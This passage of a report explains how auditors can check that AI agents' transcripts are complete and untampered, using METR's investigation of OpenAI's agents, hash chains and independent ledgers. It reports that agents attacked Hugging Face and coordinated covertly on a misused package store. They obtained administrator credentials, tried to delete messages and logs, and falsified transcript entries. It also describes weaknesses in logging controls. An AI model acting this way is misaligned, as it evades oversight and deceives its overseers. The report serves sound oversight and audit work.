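That precision holds only if being on one list doesn't make a run more or less likely to be on the other. Suppose the developer has another 500 runs on a cluster that neither team monitors. The true total is 1,500, but the lists still have 800 and 500 entries with 400 in common, so the auditor still calculates 1,000. The formula can account for runs that both lists missed by chance, but not for runs that had no chance of being on either. Two lists that draw on the same logging service have this weakness, because both will miss any run the service failed to record.

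A milder version of the problem arises when both teams are more likely to notice the same kind of run. Suppose there are 500 long runs and 1,000 short ones. The evaluation team lists 460 long and 340 short runs, and the security team lists 400 long and 100 short. The lists again have 800 and 500 entries, and if the teams work independently, they will have about 368 long and 34 short runs in common. The formula gives 995, but the true total is 1,500. The auditor can correct the estimate by applying the formula to each group separately. For long runs, 460 × 400 ÷ 368 gives 500, and for short runs, 340 × 100 ÷ 34 gives 1,000. This only works if the auditor has guessed which characteristic makes runs more likely to be noticed.

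Poor matching instead makes the estimate too high. If the two teams label runs differently and the auditor fails to recognise 40 of the 400 shared runs, the estimate rises to about 1,111. Because of these weaknesses, an estimate well above the number of runs on the developer's list is a reason to look for more records, but an estimate that agrees with that number does not show that the list is complete.

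### How METR measured the gaps in OpenAI's transcripts

The investigation at OpenAI is an unusually well-documented completeness test, because METR published its results at each stage, including the poor ones. The team began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and about 150,000 entries from the message board the agents had used. When the team asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 selected transcripts and a full copy of the board, with about 1.2 million entries. Most of the board data arrived late on the last day of the visit. In its first draft, the team said it could not draw confident conclusions, partly because it did not know how complete the data were.

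On 3 August METR proposed a broader set of data that would give more assurance. It also told OpenAI it was willing to save time by continuing with the existing data if the report clearly described the gaps. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing data, saying the full request would take substantial extra time.

METR used the message board as a second source. On the second visit, it drew 100 messages at random, excluding files, and had an AI agent search the roughly 285 transcripts METR had by then for the author of each message. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the agent found the authors of only three of those.

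Three out of 15 is 20%, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 48%. If coverage were 48%, a sample of 15 would produce three or fewer successes only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 4%, three or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. Because the upper limit is just under half, the interval barely supports METR's conclusion that its transcripts contained a minority of the activity related to the attack. This assumes that the agent did not overlook authors who were in the transcripts.

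The earlier search had missed some authors. OpenAI searched the same transcripts more closely and traced six of the 15 messages to their authors. The interval for six out of 15 is about 16% to 68%, which no longer rules out a majority. OpenAI then ran a larger test, drawing 2,000 messages at random and narrowing them to about 300 that were very clearly about the attack. It traced 25% of those to an author in the set and, allowing for authors the search had missed, estimated the share at roughly 30%. The larger sample confirmed METR's conclusion and narrowed the range considerably.

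OpenAI sent METR these results on 12 August and offered a more complete set, chosen this time by a simple search that METR could describe in its report. The search covered the two models' transcripts from the cybersecurity test, dated 7 to 13 July, and selected every one that contained the address of the main message board followed by "zz", the letters that agents put at the start of their messages. It found 1,196 transcripts: 1,074 from the internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol.

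METR then drew another 100 messages at random and repeated the test on all the transcripts it had. The AI agent traced 93 messages to the exact action that wrote them. For another six, it identified the author but not the action, mostly because the transcript ended too early or a reset had wiped the relevant part. It found no author for the remaining message.

| Transcripts searched | Messages tested | Author found | Share | 95% interval |
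|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 285, METR's search | 15 about the attack | 3 | 20% | 4% to 48% |
| About 285, OpenAI's closer search | The same 15 | 6 | 40% | 16% to 68% |
| About 285, OpenAI's larger test | About 300 about the attack | About 75 | 25% | 20% to 30% |
| About 1,300, exact action found | 100 on any subject | 93 | 93% | 86% to 97% |
| About 1,300, author found | The same 100 | 99 | 99% | 94.6% to almost 100% |

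Based on the last test, METR believes that the agents in its dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts capture a bit over 90%, because many of them have pieces missing. The second figure matches the 93 exact traces. METR also checked it by estimating how much activity had been lost to resets. Its calculation gave 7.5%, which it lowered to 3% or 4% for reasons that OpenAI redacted, so readers cannot check the adjustment.

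"Well over 95%" fairly describes the best estimate, 99%, but is somewhat stronger than 100 messages can establish, because the interval extends to just below 95%. An auditor who wanted to be confident of at least 98% would need a larger sample. Ten untraced messages out of 1,000, for example, would give a lower limit of about 98.2%. The 99% figure also depends on accepting some probable matches. METR says that an agent "clearly" wrote only two of the six messages without an exact trace and describes the other matches as likely. If only the clear ones count, the result is 95 out of 100, with an interval of about 89% to 98%.

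The figures for the 285 transcripts concern messages about the attack, while the final test covers messages of every kind. About 15% of messages clearly concerned the attack in both METR's first sample and OpenAI's larger one. If the final sample was similar, it contained about 15 such messages, and even a result of 15 out of 15 is compatible with coverage as low as 78%. The improvement over the earlier dataset is still far too large to be chance, but coverage of messages about the attack is less certain than overall coverage.

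METR's search method could also have inflated the result. METR told the AI agent to try again with creative methods whenever it failed to find an author, which makes missed matches less likely but false ones more likely. METR warns that its AI agents made errors and sometimes invented findings. One could measure how often false matches occur by secretly removing 50 transcripts whose authors are known, then counting how often the agent still claims to find an author for their messages.

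The two-list formula doesn't give a reliable total for the transcripts, because the two sets don't meet its conditions. The keyword set had about 285 transcripts and the later one 1,196. METR counted about 1,300 different transcripts altogether, so about 180 must be in both, and the formula gives a total of roughly 1,900. But OpenAI built the smaller set by searching for any of several signs of the intrusion, so it may include agents that never used the board, which would push the estimate up. One of those signs was the board address that OpenAI later used to build the larger set, which would push the estimate down. Without knowing the size of either effect, an auditor can't tell whether 1,900 is too high or too low.

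### What tracing messages could not measure

Tracing messages finds only agents that wrote one, so it would miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face alone and never posted. Only about 1,200 of the agents in the cybersecurity test took part on the board. OpenAI's search would have found agents that read the board without posting, if their transcripts recorded its address, but METR's test provides no estimate of how many of these agents the search missed.

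Checking a random sample of messages could also have missed agents that did post. METR identified about 63,000 separate messages, not counting files, or more than 50 for each agent. Suppose another 200 agents had posted twice each and were missing from the transcripts. Their 400 messages would be about 0.6% of the total, and a random sample of 100 would more likely than not contain none of them. The transcripts would include more than 99% of the messages but leave out one agent in seven.

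The copy of the board came from one section of Artifactory, the package store the agents had misused, but agents also communicated elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that this section held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication within Artifactory, a figure that METR found plausible but did not investigate carefully. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories used for message-board communication, so the activity had spread widely, but this count doesn't measure how much traffic each repository carried. If the transcripts captured 93% of the main board and nothing of the other 5%, they would cover about 88% of communication in Artifactory. The true figure is probably higher, since agents on the main board may also have written the messages elsewhere. Some agents also exchanged files outside Artifactory, through an external service and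 Hugging Face datasets. METR's scans suggest that these channels carried a small minority of the relevant communication, but the scans covered only the transcripts METR already had.

The full copy of the message data contained about 20 million entries, and METR worked with the 1.2 million that began with "zz". This filter would have removed any message without that prefix before sampling began, so METR examined the other 18.8 million entries with an OpenAI researcher. METR concluded that they did not look like deliberate communication, though the vast majority seemed related to cheating on cybersecurity tasks.

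The agents could have altered the board before OpenAI collected the copy on 20 July. OpenAI's report says that on 13 July agents gained the means to issue themselves administrator credentials for Artifactory, and that on 19 July agents in another evaluation used material left behind to regain administrator access. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw one succeed. It considers significant changes unlikely but cannot rule them out, partly because it had no transcripts from the later intrusion.

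The message board was also less independent than a second source should be, because OpenAI supplied both the board and the transcripts. METR reports no sign that OpenAI removed anything, but if a developer deleted an agent's transcript and all its messages, the tracing test would not detect the deletion.

Hugging Face's own logs would have been a more independent starting point. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face's investigation had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and an outside account that the agents had used. An auditor could have drawn 100 hostile requests at random from those logs and asked OpenAI for the transcript behind each one. The sample could have included agents that attacked without posting, and OpenAI could not have edited the list. However, this test would have been harder to carry out because the agents sent some of their traffic through a hijacked computer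 at another company and through public web services, so many requests would not identify the agent that sent them.

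## Keeping records intact from creation to reading

An auditor with a complete list knows which transcripts exist, but someone could still have edited them. Suppose an AI agent spends a night repairing code on a company's servers, and an auditor reads the transcript four months later. Several programs and people handle the file in between, and any of them could change it.

### From the agent to the auditor's screen

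The harness, the program that passes messages between a model and its tools, usually writes the transcript. If it leaves something out, every later copy has the same gap. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of the records that harnesses write, found such gaps in SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness. SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time, such as a request to run a command. When a model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. For this and one other reason, 19 of 28 records in one set of runs lacked calls that the model had made. The records looked complete, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they had kept a separate copy of the traffic between harness and model.

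The harness often saves the transcript first on the machine where the agent works. The agent, or anyone with administrator access, may be able to edit or delete it there, and a crash can erase the latest entries. If the harness immediately sends a copy of each entry to another machine, the auditor can compare the two versions.

The company then keeps the transcript in central storage, where an administrator, an intruder or a routine deletion job could alter or remove it. The auditor can detect this only if some trace of the original left the company's control before the change.

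When the auditor asks for the transcript, an employee exports it. The export software may cut off long files or drop fields, and the employee, who now knows which file the auditor wants, could edit it. The auditor can check the delivered file against the same early trace. Harmless format changes will also cause a mismatch, so the auditor should ask for the file exactly as the company stored it. Checking the file again on the auditor's own computer would reveal whether someone swapped or damaged it in transit.

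Finally, the auditor reads the transcript through a viewer or an AI summary, either of which can misrepresent it. Dai and colleagues asked three AI models to quote the passages that supported their answers about a run. Between 4% and 15% of the quotations, depending on the model, appeared nowhere in the material. The auditor can catch this kind of error by searching the original file for the quoted text.

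### Hashes and hash chains

The early trace can be a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. Changing one comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If a developer gives an auditor the hash of a transcript before sharing the transcript itself, the auditor can later detect whether the developer substituted another version.

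Hashes can leak a little information about very short or predictable files, because an outsider can guess the contents, hash the guess and compare the two hashes. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) prevent this in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* by mixing a secret random value, called a salt, into each item's hash. The developer reveals the salt when it hands over the item.

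In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone edits entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 41. To hide the edit, they would have to recompute entry 41, then 42, and so on to the end.

A chain does not protect its last entry, because nothing follows it. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain revealed edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the final event. The 90% detection rate depends on the positions they chose, which included the last two events, so it does not measure how often tampering would go undetected in practice.

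A more serious weakness is that anyone who controls the whole log can rewrite it and recompute every hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for authorising agents' actions, notes that only a value stored elsewhere would reveal such a rewrite. The company therefore has to send the newest hash to an outsider at regular intervals.

### A Merkle tree of four records

A Merkle tree combines the hashes of many records into a single value, called the root. A toy version with two-digit hashes could combine two hashes by multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adding the results and keeping the last two digits. With a little arithmetic, anyone could find different hashes that give the same result, so real systems use a function like SHA-256 in the same tree structure.

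Suppose four transcripts have the hashes 14, 58, 83 and 26. The developer combines them in pairs, then combines the results:

- Records 1 and 2: 3 × 14 + 7 × 58 = 448, which gives 48.
- Records 3 and 4: 3 × 83 + 7 × 26 = 431, which gives 31.
- Root: 3 × 48 + 7 × 31 = 361, which gives 61.

The developer gives the auditor the root, 61, and the number of records, four. When the auditor later asks for record 2, the developer supplies the file and two other values from the tree, 14 and 31. The auditor hashes the file and gets 58, combines 14 with 58 to get 48, and combines 48 with 31 to get 61. This matches the root, so the auditor has confirmed that the file is the one the developer committed to, without seeing the other three records. Cryptographers call this an inclusion proof.

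If the developer had edited record 2, its hash might be 70. Combining 14 with 70 gives 32, and combining 32 with 31 gives 13, which does not match.

Suppose the developer deletes record 2 and rebuilds the tree from the remaining three. Records 1 and 3 form a pair, which gives 23. Record 4 has no partner, so its hash moves up unchanged, and the new root is 51. An auditor who kept the old root can see that it has changed, but one who didn't would receive a log of three records with root 51, and every inclusion proof would work. For this reason, transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, a guide to such logs, tells users to keep their own copies of old roots.

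The root also changes with each new record, even if nobody tampers with the old ones. A consistency proof shows that a longer log still contains the shorter one. When the log held three records, its root was 25. After adding record 4, the developer supplies 48, 83 and 26. The auditor combines 48 with 83 to recompute the old root, 25, then combines 83 with 26 to get 31, and 48 with 31 to get the new root, 61. Both roots match, so the first three records have not changed, and the auditor doesn't have to read them again.

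The proofs stay short as the tree grows, because each extra level doubles the number of records the tree can hold. For 10,000 transcripts, an inclusion proof needs at most 14 hashes, or about 450 bytes.

### Logs that outsiders can check

Researchers developed these tools over several decades to deal with increasingly untrustworthy record keepers. *NovaFabric* (2026), a proposal for sealing records of agent runs, traces linked hashes to Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, who in 1991 wanted to prove when a digital document existed. A service that stamps documents with the date could backdate one. If each stamp depends on the stamps before it, the service would have to change every later stamp to backdate a document, and other customers already hold those stamps.

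In 1999, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described a way to protect the logs of a computer that is trustworthy until an attacker takes it over. The computer protects each entry with a secret key, then derives the next key from it and destroys the old one. An attacker who breaks in finds only the current key, so they cannot alter earlier entries undetected, but they can write anything from then on. The method suits break-ins better than audits of a company that might have wanted to alter its logs from the start.

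In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) assumed that the log's operator could never be trusted. In their design, outsiders collect the operator's signed roots and demand inclusion and consistency proofs. At least one of these auditors must be honest, and the auditors must compare the roots they receive, because the operator could otherwise show each of them a different log. For a log of 80 million events, their prototype needed 3 kilobytes of data to prove that a given event was present, where a simple hash chain might need 800 megabytes. It recorded 1,750 events a second on a single processor core. Crosby and Wallach also warn that a log nobody audits offers no protection, because an operator who knows that nobody will check a new entry can alter it without being caught.

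Certificate Transparency applies the same idea to the web. A browser uses a certificate to confirm that it has reached, for example, a bank's real website. If a certificate issuer makes a mistake or is hacked, a criminal can obtain a certificate for the bank's address. To help expose such certificates, Certificate Transparency has issuers enter the certificates they issue in public append-only logs. Log operators can add entries but cannot remove any without being detected. The bank can search these logs for certificates it never requested. According to *Right to History* (2026), which proposes similar logs for the actions of AI agents, the system now protects billions of certificates.

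Two features that make Certificate Transparency work are missing from AI logs. Website owners have a strong reason to search the logs, and major browsers reject certificates without proof of logging, so an unlogged certificate is nearly useless. Few outsiders have as strong a reason to search an AI company's transcripts, and an agent's command usually works whether or not anyone records it. A developer could imitate the browsers' rule by sending agents' actions through a gateway that logs each action before carrying it out. The developer could also publish the root of its transcript log every hour without revealing what any transcript contains, but someone outside the company would need to keep and check the roots.

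### Timestamps, witnesses, storage and custody forms

A trusted timestamp is the simplest way to place a hash with an outsider. The developer sends the hash to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the result. The signature shows that the file existed by that time, provided the service's clock is accurate and its key is secure. But it doesn't show that the developer stamped only one version, so a developer could have two versions of the same transcript stamped on the same day and later produce whichever it preferred.

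Karamuk and colleagues reduce reliance on any one service by registering a commitment with several independent servers, so that the recorded time is reliable if at least one required server is honest. They designed the system for committing to records before a random draw, but the registration works equally well for committing to a log. In their tests, preparing a commitment to 100,000 items took 0.2 seconds and used 67 bytes per item. At that rate, 10,000 transcripts would need 670 kilobytes.

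The servers act as witnesses, outside parties that hold a copy of the hash and can later confirm it. An auditor who expects to return can also be a witness by taking away a copy of the latest root after each visit.

Write-once storage prevents files from being overwritten or deleted until a set date. It preserves the record as well as revealing changes to it, whereas a hash only reveals changes. But the auditor has to trust whoever configures and runs the storage, which may be the developer itself, because an administrator may be able to switch off the lock or store a version that was already edited.

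A public blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, so no single company can rewrite it. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated that placing one root there for every 100 events would cost $6,885 per 100,000 events on the main Ethereum network, but $2.30 on a network built on top of it. These figures combine measurements on a test network with assumed prices, which fluctuate. The researchers argue that a blockchain is worthwhile when parties to a dispute have not agreed beforehand on an intermediary. An auditor and a developer can name a timestamping service in their contract, so they will seldom need a blockchain.

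A custody form records who has handled a piece of evidence. When investigators collect a file, they write down where it came from, who collected it, when, and its hash. Everyone who receives the file afterwards recomputes the hash, signs, and notes the time and purpose. Investigators then work on copies and keep the original sealed. Suppose an engineer exports the overnight agent's transcript at 10:05 and records its hash, a colleague copies it to a drive at 10:20, and the auditor finds at 10:40 that the hash has changed. With only the hash, the auditor would know that the file had changed but not when, whereas if the colleague's entry shows the original hash, the auditor can tell that the change happened after 10:20.

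Custody forms usually begin when someone collects the evidence, which in an AI audit may be months after the system wrote it. A developer can close most of this gap by having its logging system send out a hash as each run ends, so that auditors can check the first entry on the form against that hash.

| Method | Main cost | Whom the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain that the developer signs itself | Negligible | The developer |
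| Trusted timestamp | Low | The timestamping service |
| Public append-only log | Low, plus outsiders' time to check it | The log's operator, unless outsiders compare roots |
| Several independent servers | A registration with each server | At least one of the servers |
| Write-once storage | Space for every record until its release date | Whoever runs the storage |
| Public blockchain | From about $2 to several thousand dollars per 100,000 events | The network as a whole |
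| Custody form | Staff time at each handover | The people who sign it |

If a method stores only a hash and the company loses or destroys the transcript, the hash shows that a file existed but cannot be used to recover it. A company can still delete personal data from a record after storing its hash. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers a hash of each entry's contents, so the operator can erase the contents and leave the chain intact. The auditor can then confirm that the entry existed and that someone erased it, but not what it contained.

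### Tamper-evident logs built for AI

Much recent work on AI logs combines these older tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that organisations deploying agents make their logs tamper-evident, meaning that any change will show. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that it does not require cryptographic protection for those records.

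Bindschaedler and colleagues built and tested the Agent Flight Recorder. It records what the agent proposed to do, which rules the software checked, whether a person approved, what ran and what changed. It then chains the entries, builds a Merkle tree over every 100 entries and publishes the root. The full system took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes of storage to record an event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. With all its layers in place, it detected every edit, deletion and reordering that the researchers tried, as well as conflicting versions of the same log. Only 38 of the events were real, from five coding runs, and the rest were synthetic. The researchers also chose not to record the model's written reasoning, which an auditor investigating deception would want to read.

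*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) presents another log whose performance has been measured. The log records an AI system's policy decisions, such as whether to allow an action, but it has no public service or outside witness, so it provides evidence only within the company. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes an architecture for protecting selected records and notes that outsiders must still trust the operator if an append-only log is kept inside the operator's own systems. *NovaFabric* describes how to seal the record of an entire agent run with a signature, a trusted timestamp and an entry in a Merkle log.

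Other proposals would move the record-keeping into hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that individual AI chips could occasionally save a signed hash of the model weights in their memory, and estimates that this is one to five years away. These hashes would help show which model a company trained or ran, but not what its agents did.

Speed and storage are therefore unlikely to prevent a developer from adopting tamper-evident logs. However, the published tests have mostly measured whether a log reveals later changes, and several of the designs explicitly do not address whether the entries were true or complete when first recorded.

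### Records that are false from the start

A commitment makes later changes to a record detectable, but it doesn't show that the record was true when it was written. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this with aider, another coding harness, by adding a hash chain to its records and making it write false ones in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 because nobody had changed the records after aider wrote them.

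AI agents have also falsified records without anyone instructing them to. In the investigation at OpenAI, METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which agents had falsified some entries. All the cases were small tests that were easy to spot, and METR looked for subtler or more extensive falsification but found none. Its automated search missed several cases the team knew about, so the true number is probably higher. METR also accepts that a sufficiently ambitious falsification might leave no sign in the transcript, although it would then expect to have seen some cases of intermediate severity.

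The entries were false when they reached the log, so hashing the finished transcripts would not have exposed them. But hashes could have helped METR check for redaction. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and METR noticed no evidence that it had. METR could have checked this claim itself if OpenAI had deposited a hash of each transcript with an outsider as the run ended.

Careful reading is a poor substitute for such checks. Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 records, then asked AI models and people whether the records they saw, some of them untouched, had been tampered with. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the untouched ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the untouched ones. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the untouched ones.

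### A second record beyond the system's reach

An agent that can alter its own log can give an auditor a false account, so the program that writes the log should run where the agent cannot reach it. Some agents in the OpenAI incident found that they could edit or delete log files in their own workspace, but this did not affect the transcripts METR read, which OpenAI's systems stored elsewhere. The falsified entries show that even a log stored out of the agent's reach can receive false information from a part of the system that the agent controls.

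Auditors therefore need a second record from a source that the agent and its harness cannot influence. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives the example of an invented firm that claims a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. The agent's signed log shows three such emails, and every signature is valid. The firm's mail gateway, which all outgoing email must pass through, shows four. The fourth may have come from the agent or from a person using the same account, but an auditor who saw only the agent's log would not have known it existed.

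Zhao and colleagues turn this into a general argument. In a given month, an agent might send three approved emails, or it might also send an unapproved fourth and leave it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the log cannot tell whether the firm's claim is true. Signatures and hash chains don't help, since they would verify in both cases. Disproving the claim takes only one email that the agent certainly sent and that has no matching entry in a complete record of approvals. The argument assumes that whoever keeps the second record is accurate and independent of the party under audit, and the researchers have not tested the method on a real system.

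Dai and colleagues built and tested a second record. Their software runs outside the harness and keeps its own log of everything that passes between harness and model, every process that starts and every file that changes. Comparing the two records reveals entries missing from the harness's record and entries that appear only there. This comparison caught all 28 false records that the hash chain had missed. In a later test, with the rules fixed before the records were created, it caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched records.

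Monitoring only the messages to the model would have missed some falsified results. In 14 runs, the researchers had a harness change any failed test result to a pass before either the model or the record received it. The ledger of messages therefore contained the same false passes as the record. The ledger of processes, which separately recorded how each test ended, exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

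The comparison can also miss false passages. Dai and colleagues gave an AI model the checking rules and asked it to insert some. Of 100 attempts, the check missed the 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. A stricter version caught all 50 attempts in a second round but raised false alarms on two of 21 untouched records from one harness. The runs lasted at most seven minutes each, so the results may not apply to agents that work for days and produce millions of tokens. The ledger also took up 2.8 times as much storage as the records it checked, though the researchers calculate that 1.1 times would be enough.

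None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that ran the agent. Three keep an append-only log, but the same software writes it, and the other 13 have no such log.

Who should keep the second record depends on whom the auditor suspects. A mail gateway or ledger run by another team inside the company can expose an agent that misreports its actions. It offers less protection if the company itself wants to hide something, because the same managers may control both records. In one set of runs, Dai and colleagues checked their own ledger against the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls, and every copy matched. That check works for a company that rents its model. If the company under audit built the model and runs it on its own systems, it is also the provider, so the independent copy has to come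 from another outside party, such as a cloud host, a customer or the owner of a website that the agent visited.

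## Deciding how many records to read and from which groups

Once an auditor has a complete list of records that nobody can secretly change, someone has to decide how many to read. The developer and the auditor may want different numbers. In Concord v. Anthropic, a copyright case, the parties brought the court a dispute over how many chatbot records to sample. The right number depends mainly on how rare a problem the auditor wants to find, and much less on how many records the developer holds.

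### The chance that a sample contains a bad record

Suppose a share *p* of the records is bad, meaning that they show the problem the auditor is looking for. A record drawn at random is clean with probability 1 − *p*. If the auditor draws *n* records, all of them are clean with a probability of roughly (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of drawing at least one bad record is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In the running example, 100 of the 10,000 transcripts are bad, so *p* is 0.01. A sample of 200 has about a 13.4% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of containing no bad transcripts, and therefore about an 86.6% chance of containing at least one.

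This formula is slightly off because it applies only if the auditor puts each transcript back before drawing the next. Without replacement, each clean transcript drawn leaves one fewer on the list. The first transcript is clean with probability 9,900/10,000, the second with probability 9,899/9,999, and so on down to 9,701/9,801 for the 200th. Multiplying all 200 fractions gives 0.131, so the exact chance of drawing at least one transcript that isn't clean is 86.9%.

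The correction for a finite population is small here because the auditor reads only 2% of the transcripts. It matters more when the auditor reads a large share of them. If a developer had only 400 transcripts, four of them bad, a random sample of 200 would contain at least one bad transcript 93.8% of the time, while the simple formula would give 86.6%.

Apart from this correction, the size of the population makes no difference. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, says that the number of items has virtually no effect on sample size unless the population is very small. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish edition of ISA 530, says the same. A rule such as "read 2% of the transcripts" is therefore a poor way to set a sample size. It gives 200 transcripts from a population of 10,000 but only 20 from a population of 1,000, and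 a sample of 20 has only about an 18% chance of revealing a problem that affects 1% of transcripts. From a million transcripts it gives 20,000, far more than an auditor needs to find a problem that common.

### What a clean sample allows an auditor to say

To find the sample size that gives a 95% chance of detection, the auditor sets the chance of an entirely clean sample to 5% and solves for *n*:

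*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad record, an auditor needs to read 299 randomly chosen records if 1% are bad, and about ten times as many, 2,995, if 0.1% are bad. The number needed is roughly three divided by the rate, because ln 0.05 is close to −3. If there are only 10,000 records in total, the two figures fall to 294 and 2,588.

If the auditor reads 300 transcripts and finds no bad ones, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the transcripts are bad. If 1% or more were bad, a sample of this size would come up clean less than 5% of the time. But the result is still compatible with as many as 97 bad transcripts among 10,000, or almost 10,000 among a million. It therefore cannot support a claim that something never happened, such as the claim, which Apollo is assessing at OpenAI, that models have not attempted subversion during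 internal use.

Financial auditors reason similarly. They first choose a tolerable rate, the highest rate of failures they would accept without changing their plans. In an example in AS 2315, the tolerable rate is 5% and the auditor checks 60 items. If none has failed, the auditor may conclude that the risk of the true rate exceeding 5% is acceptably low. If two or more have failed, the risk may be unacceptably high. The conclusion from a clean sample matches the formula, since a population with 5% failures would produce a clean sample of 60 only 4.6% of the time.

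A tolerable rate of 5% may be reasonable for missing signatures on payment forms, but for agents breaking into other companies' systems, it would mean tolerating 500 break-ins in 10,000 transcripts. Auditors of AI developers therefore need to choose a rate based on how serious the harm is, and to publish it, because readers cannot interpret "we found nothing" without it.

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) apply the same arithmetic to audits of whether people still understand AI research that AI systems may have largely carried out. They propose that independent auditors question the researchers who directed the work. If 25% of contributions would fail such an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If only 1% would fail, the chance is about 16%, and Bodkin and colleagues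 accept that when failures are this rare, auditors need to use signs of risk to choose which contributions to audit.

Measuring how common a problem is takes more reading than detecting it. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues calculate in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) that about 200 transcripts are enough to measure a rate below 10% to within five percentage points. That would distinguish a 1% rate from a 10% rate, but not from a 2% rate. Measuring a 1% rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 transcripts.

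### Readers who miss bad records

The calculations so far assume that readers recognise every bad record in the sample. If they recognise only a share *s* of them, the auditor replaces *p* in the formulas with *p* × *s*. With *s* at 70% and 1% of records bad, each draw has a 0.7% chance of producing a bad record that a reader recognises, and the required sample grows from 299 to 427. In the running example, an auditor who reads only 200 transcripts has about a 76% chance of finding misconduct instead of 87%.

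| Share of records that are bad | Readers recognise all | Readers recognise 70% | Readers recognise 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 85 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 427 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,279 | 5,990 |

*Records needed for a 95% chance of detection, without the correction for a finite population*

Mohl and colleagues faced this problem when they used AI models to scan transcripts for flaws in benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems. They assumed that human readers would recognise 80% of flawed transcripts and that scanners would recognise 50%. On those assumptions, the humans would need to read about 75 transcripts to rule out a flaw rate of 5%, and the scanners would need about 120.

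When the researchers compared the scanners with human reviewers, the scanners' recognition rates ranged from 17% to 93%, depending on the model and the type of flaw. At 17%, the auditor would need 351 transcripts instead of 120. Even 351 may be too few, because the 17% estimate is based on so few confirmed examples that its interval runs from zero to 46%. The researchers also warn that the human reviewers may have missed some flaws.

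A larger sample does not help auditors find a kind of misconduct that their readers cannot recognise. AS 2315 calls this nonsampling risk and notes that an auditor could examine every transaction and still fail to detect a misstatement. Before choosing a sample size, auditors should estimate how often their readers recognise misconduct by testing them on transcripts with known problems.

### Reading more from the riskier groups

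An auditor who suspects that some kinds of transcript are worse than others can read more of those kinds. In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the population into groups and draws a separate random sample from each. Suppose all the transcripts are on the list this time, and overnight research tasks account for 2,000 of the 10,000 transcripts and 80 of the 100 bad ones. If the auditor draws 100 transcripts from the overnight tasks and 100 from the other 8,000, the auditor still reads 200 transcripts, but the chance of drawing at least one bad one rises from 87% to about 99%.

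The improvement depends on suspecting the right group. If all 100 bad transcripts were among the other 8,000, an auditor using the same split would find at least one only about 72% of the time, which is worse than with a simple random sample. The auditor would still have some chance of noticing the mistake, but would have had none if they had drawn all 200 from the overnight tasks.

The auditor also has to correct for the uneven sampling when estimating how common the problem is. Suppose the auditor reads 100 overnight transcripts and 100 others, and finds four bad ones, all overnight. The raw rate of 4 in 200, or 2%, overstates the problem because overnight tasks make up half the sample but only a fifth of the population. Applying the overnight rate of 4 in 100 to all 2,000 overnight tasks gives an estimate of about 80 bad transcripts, and the estimate for the other 8,000 tasks is about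 zero. The estimate for the whole population is therefore about 80 in 10,000, or 0.8%. IAASA and the PCAOB both tell auditors to project each group's results separately and then combine them.

Financial auditors can also concentrate on large items by drawing individual dollars at random and examining the invoice each dollar belongs to. A $50,000 invoice is then 50 times as likely to be selected as a $1,000 one. An AI auditor can similarly draw tokens at random and read the record each token belongs to, which makes sense if every extra action gives an agent another chance to misbehave.

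For example, suppose 9,000 transcripts have 100,000 tokens each and 1,000 have five million. If auditors draw 200 tokens at random and read the transcripts they fall in, about 169 of the draws will land in long transcripts, whereas a simple random sample of 200 transcripts would contain about 20 long ones. The drawback is that only about 31 draws are left to represent the 9,000 short transcripts, so a single bad short transcript can change the estimate a lot. Each draw that lands on one adds about 295 to the estimated total number of bad transcripts, compared with about six for a draw that lands on a bad long transcript.

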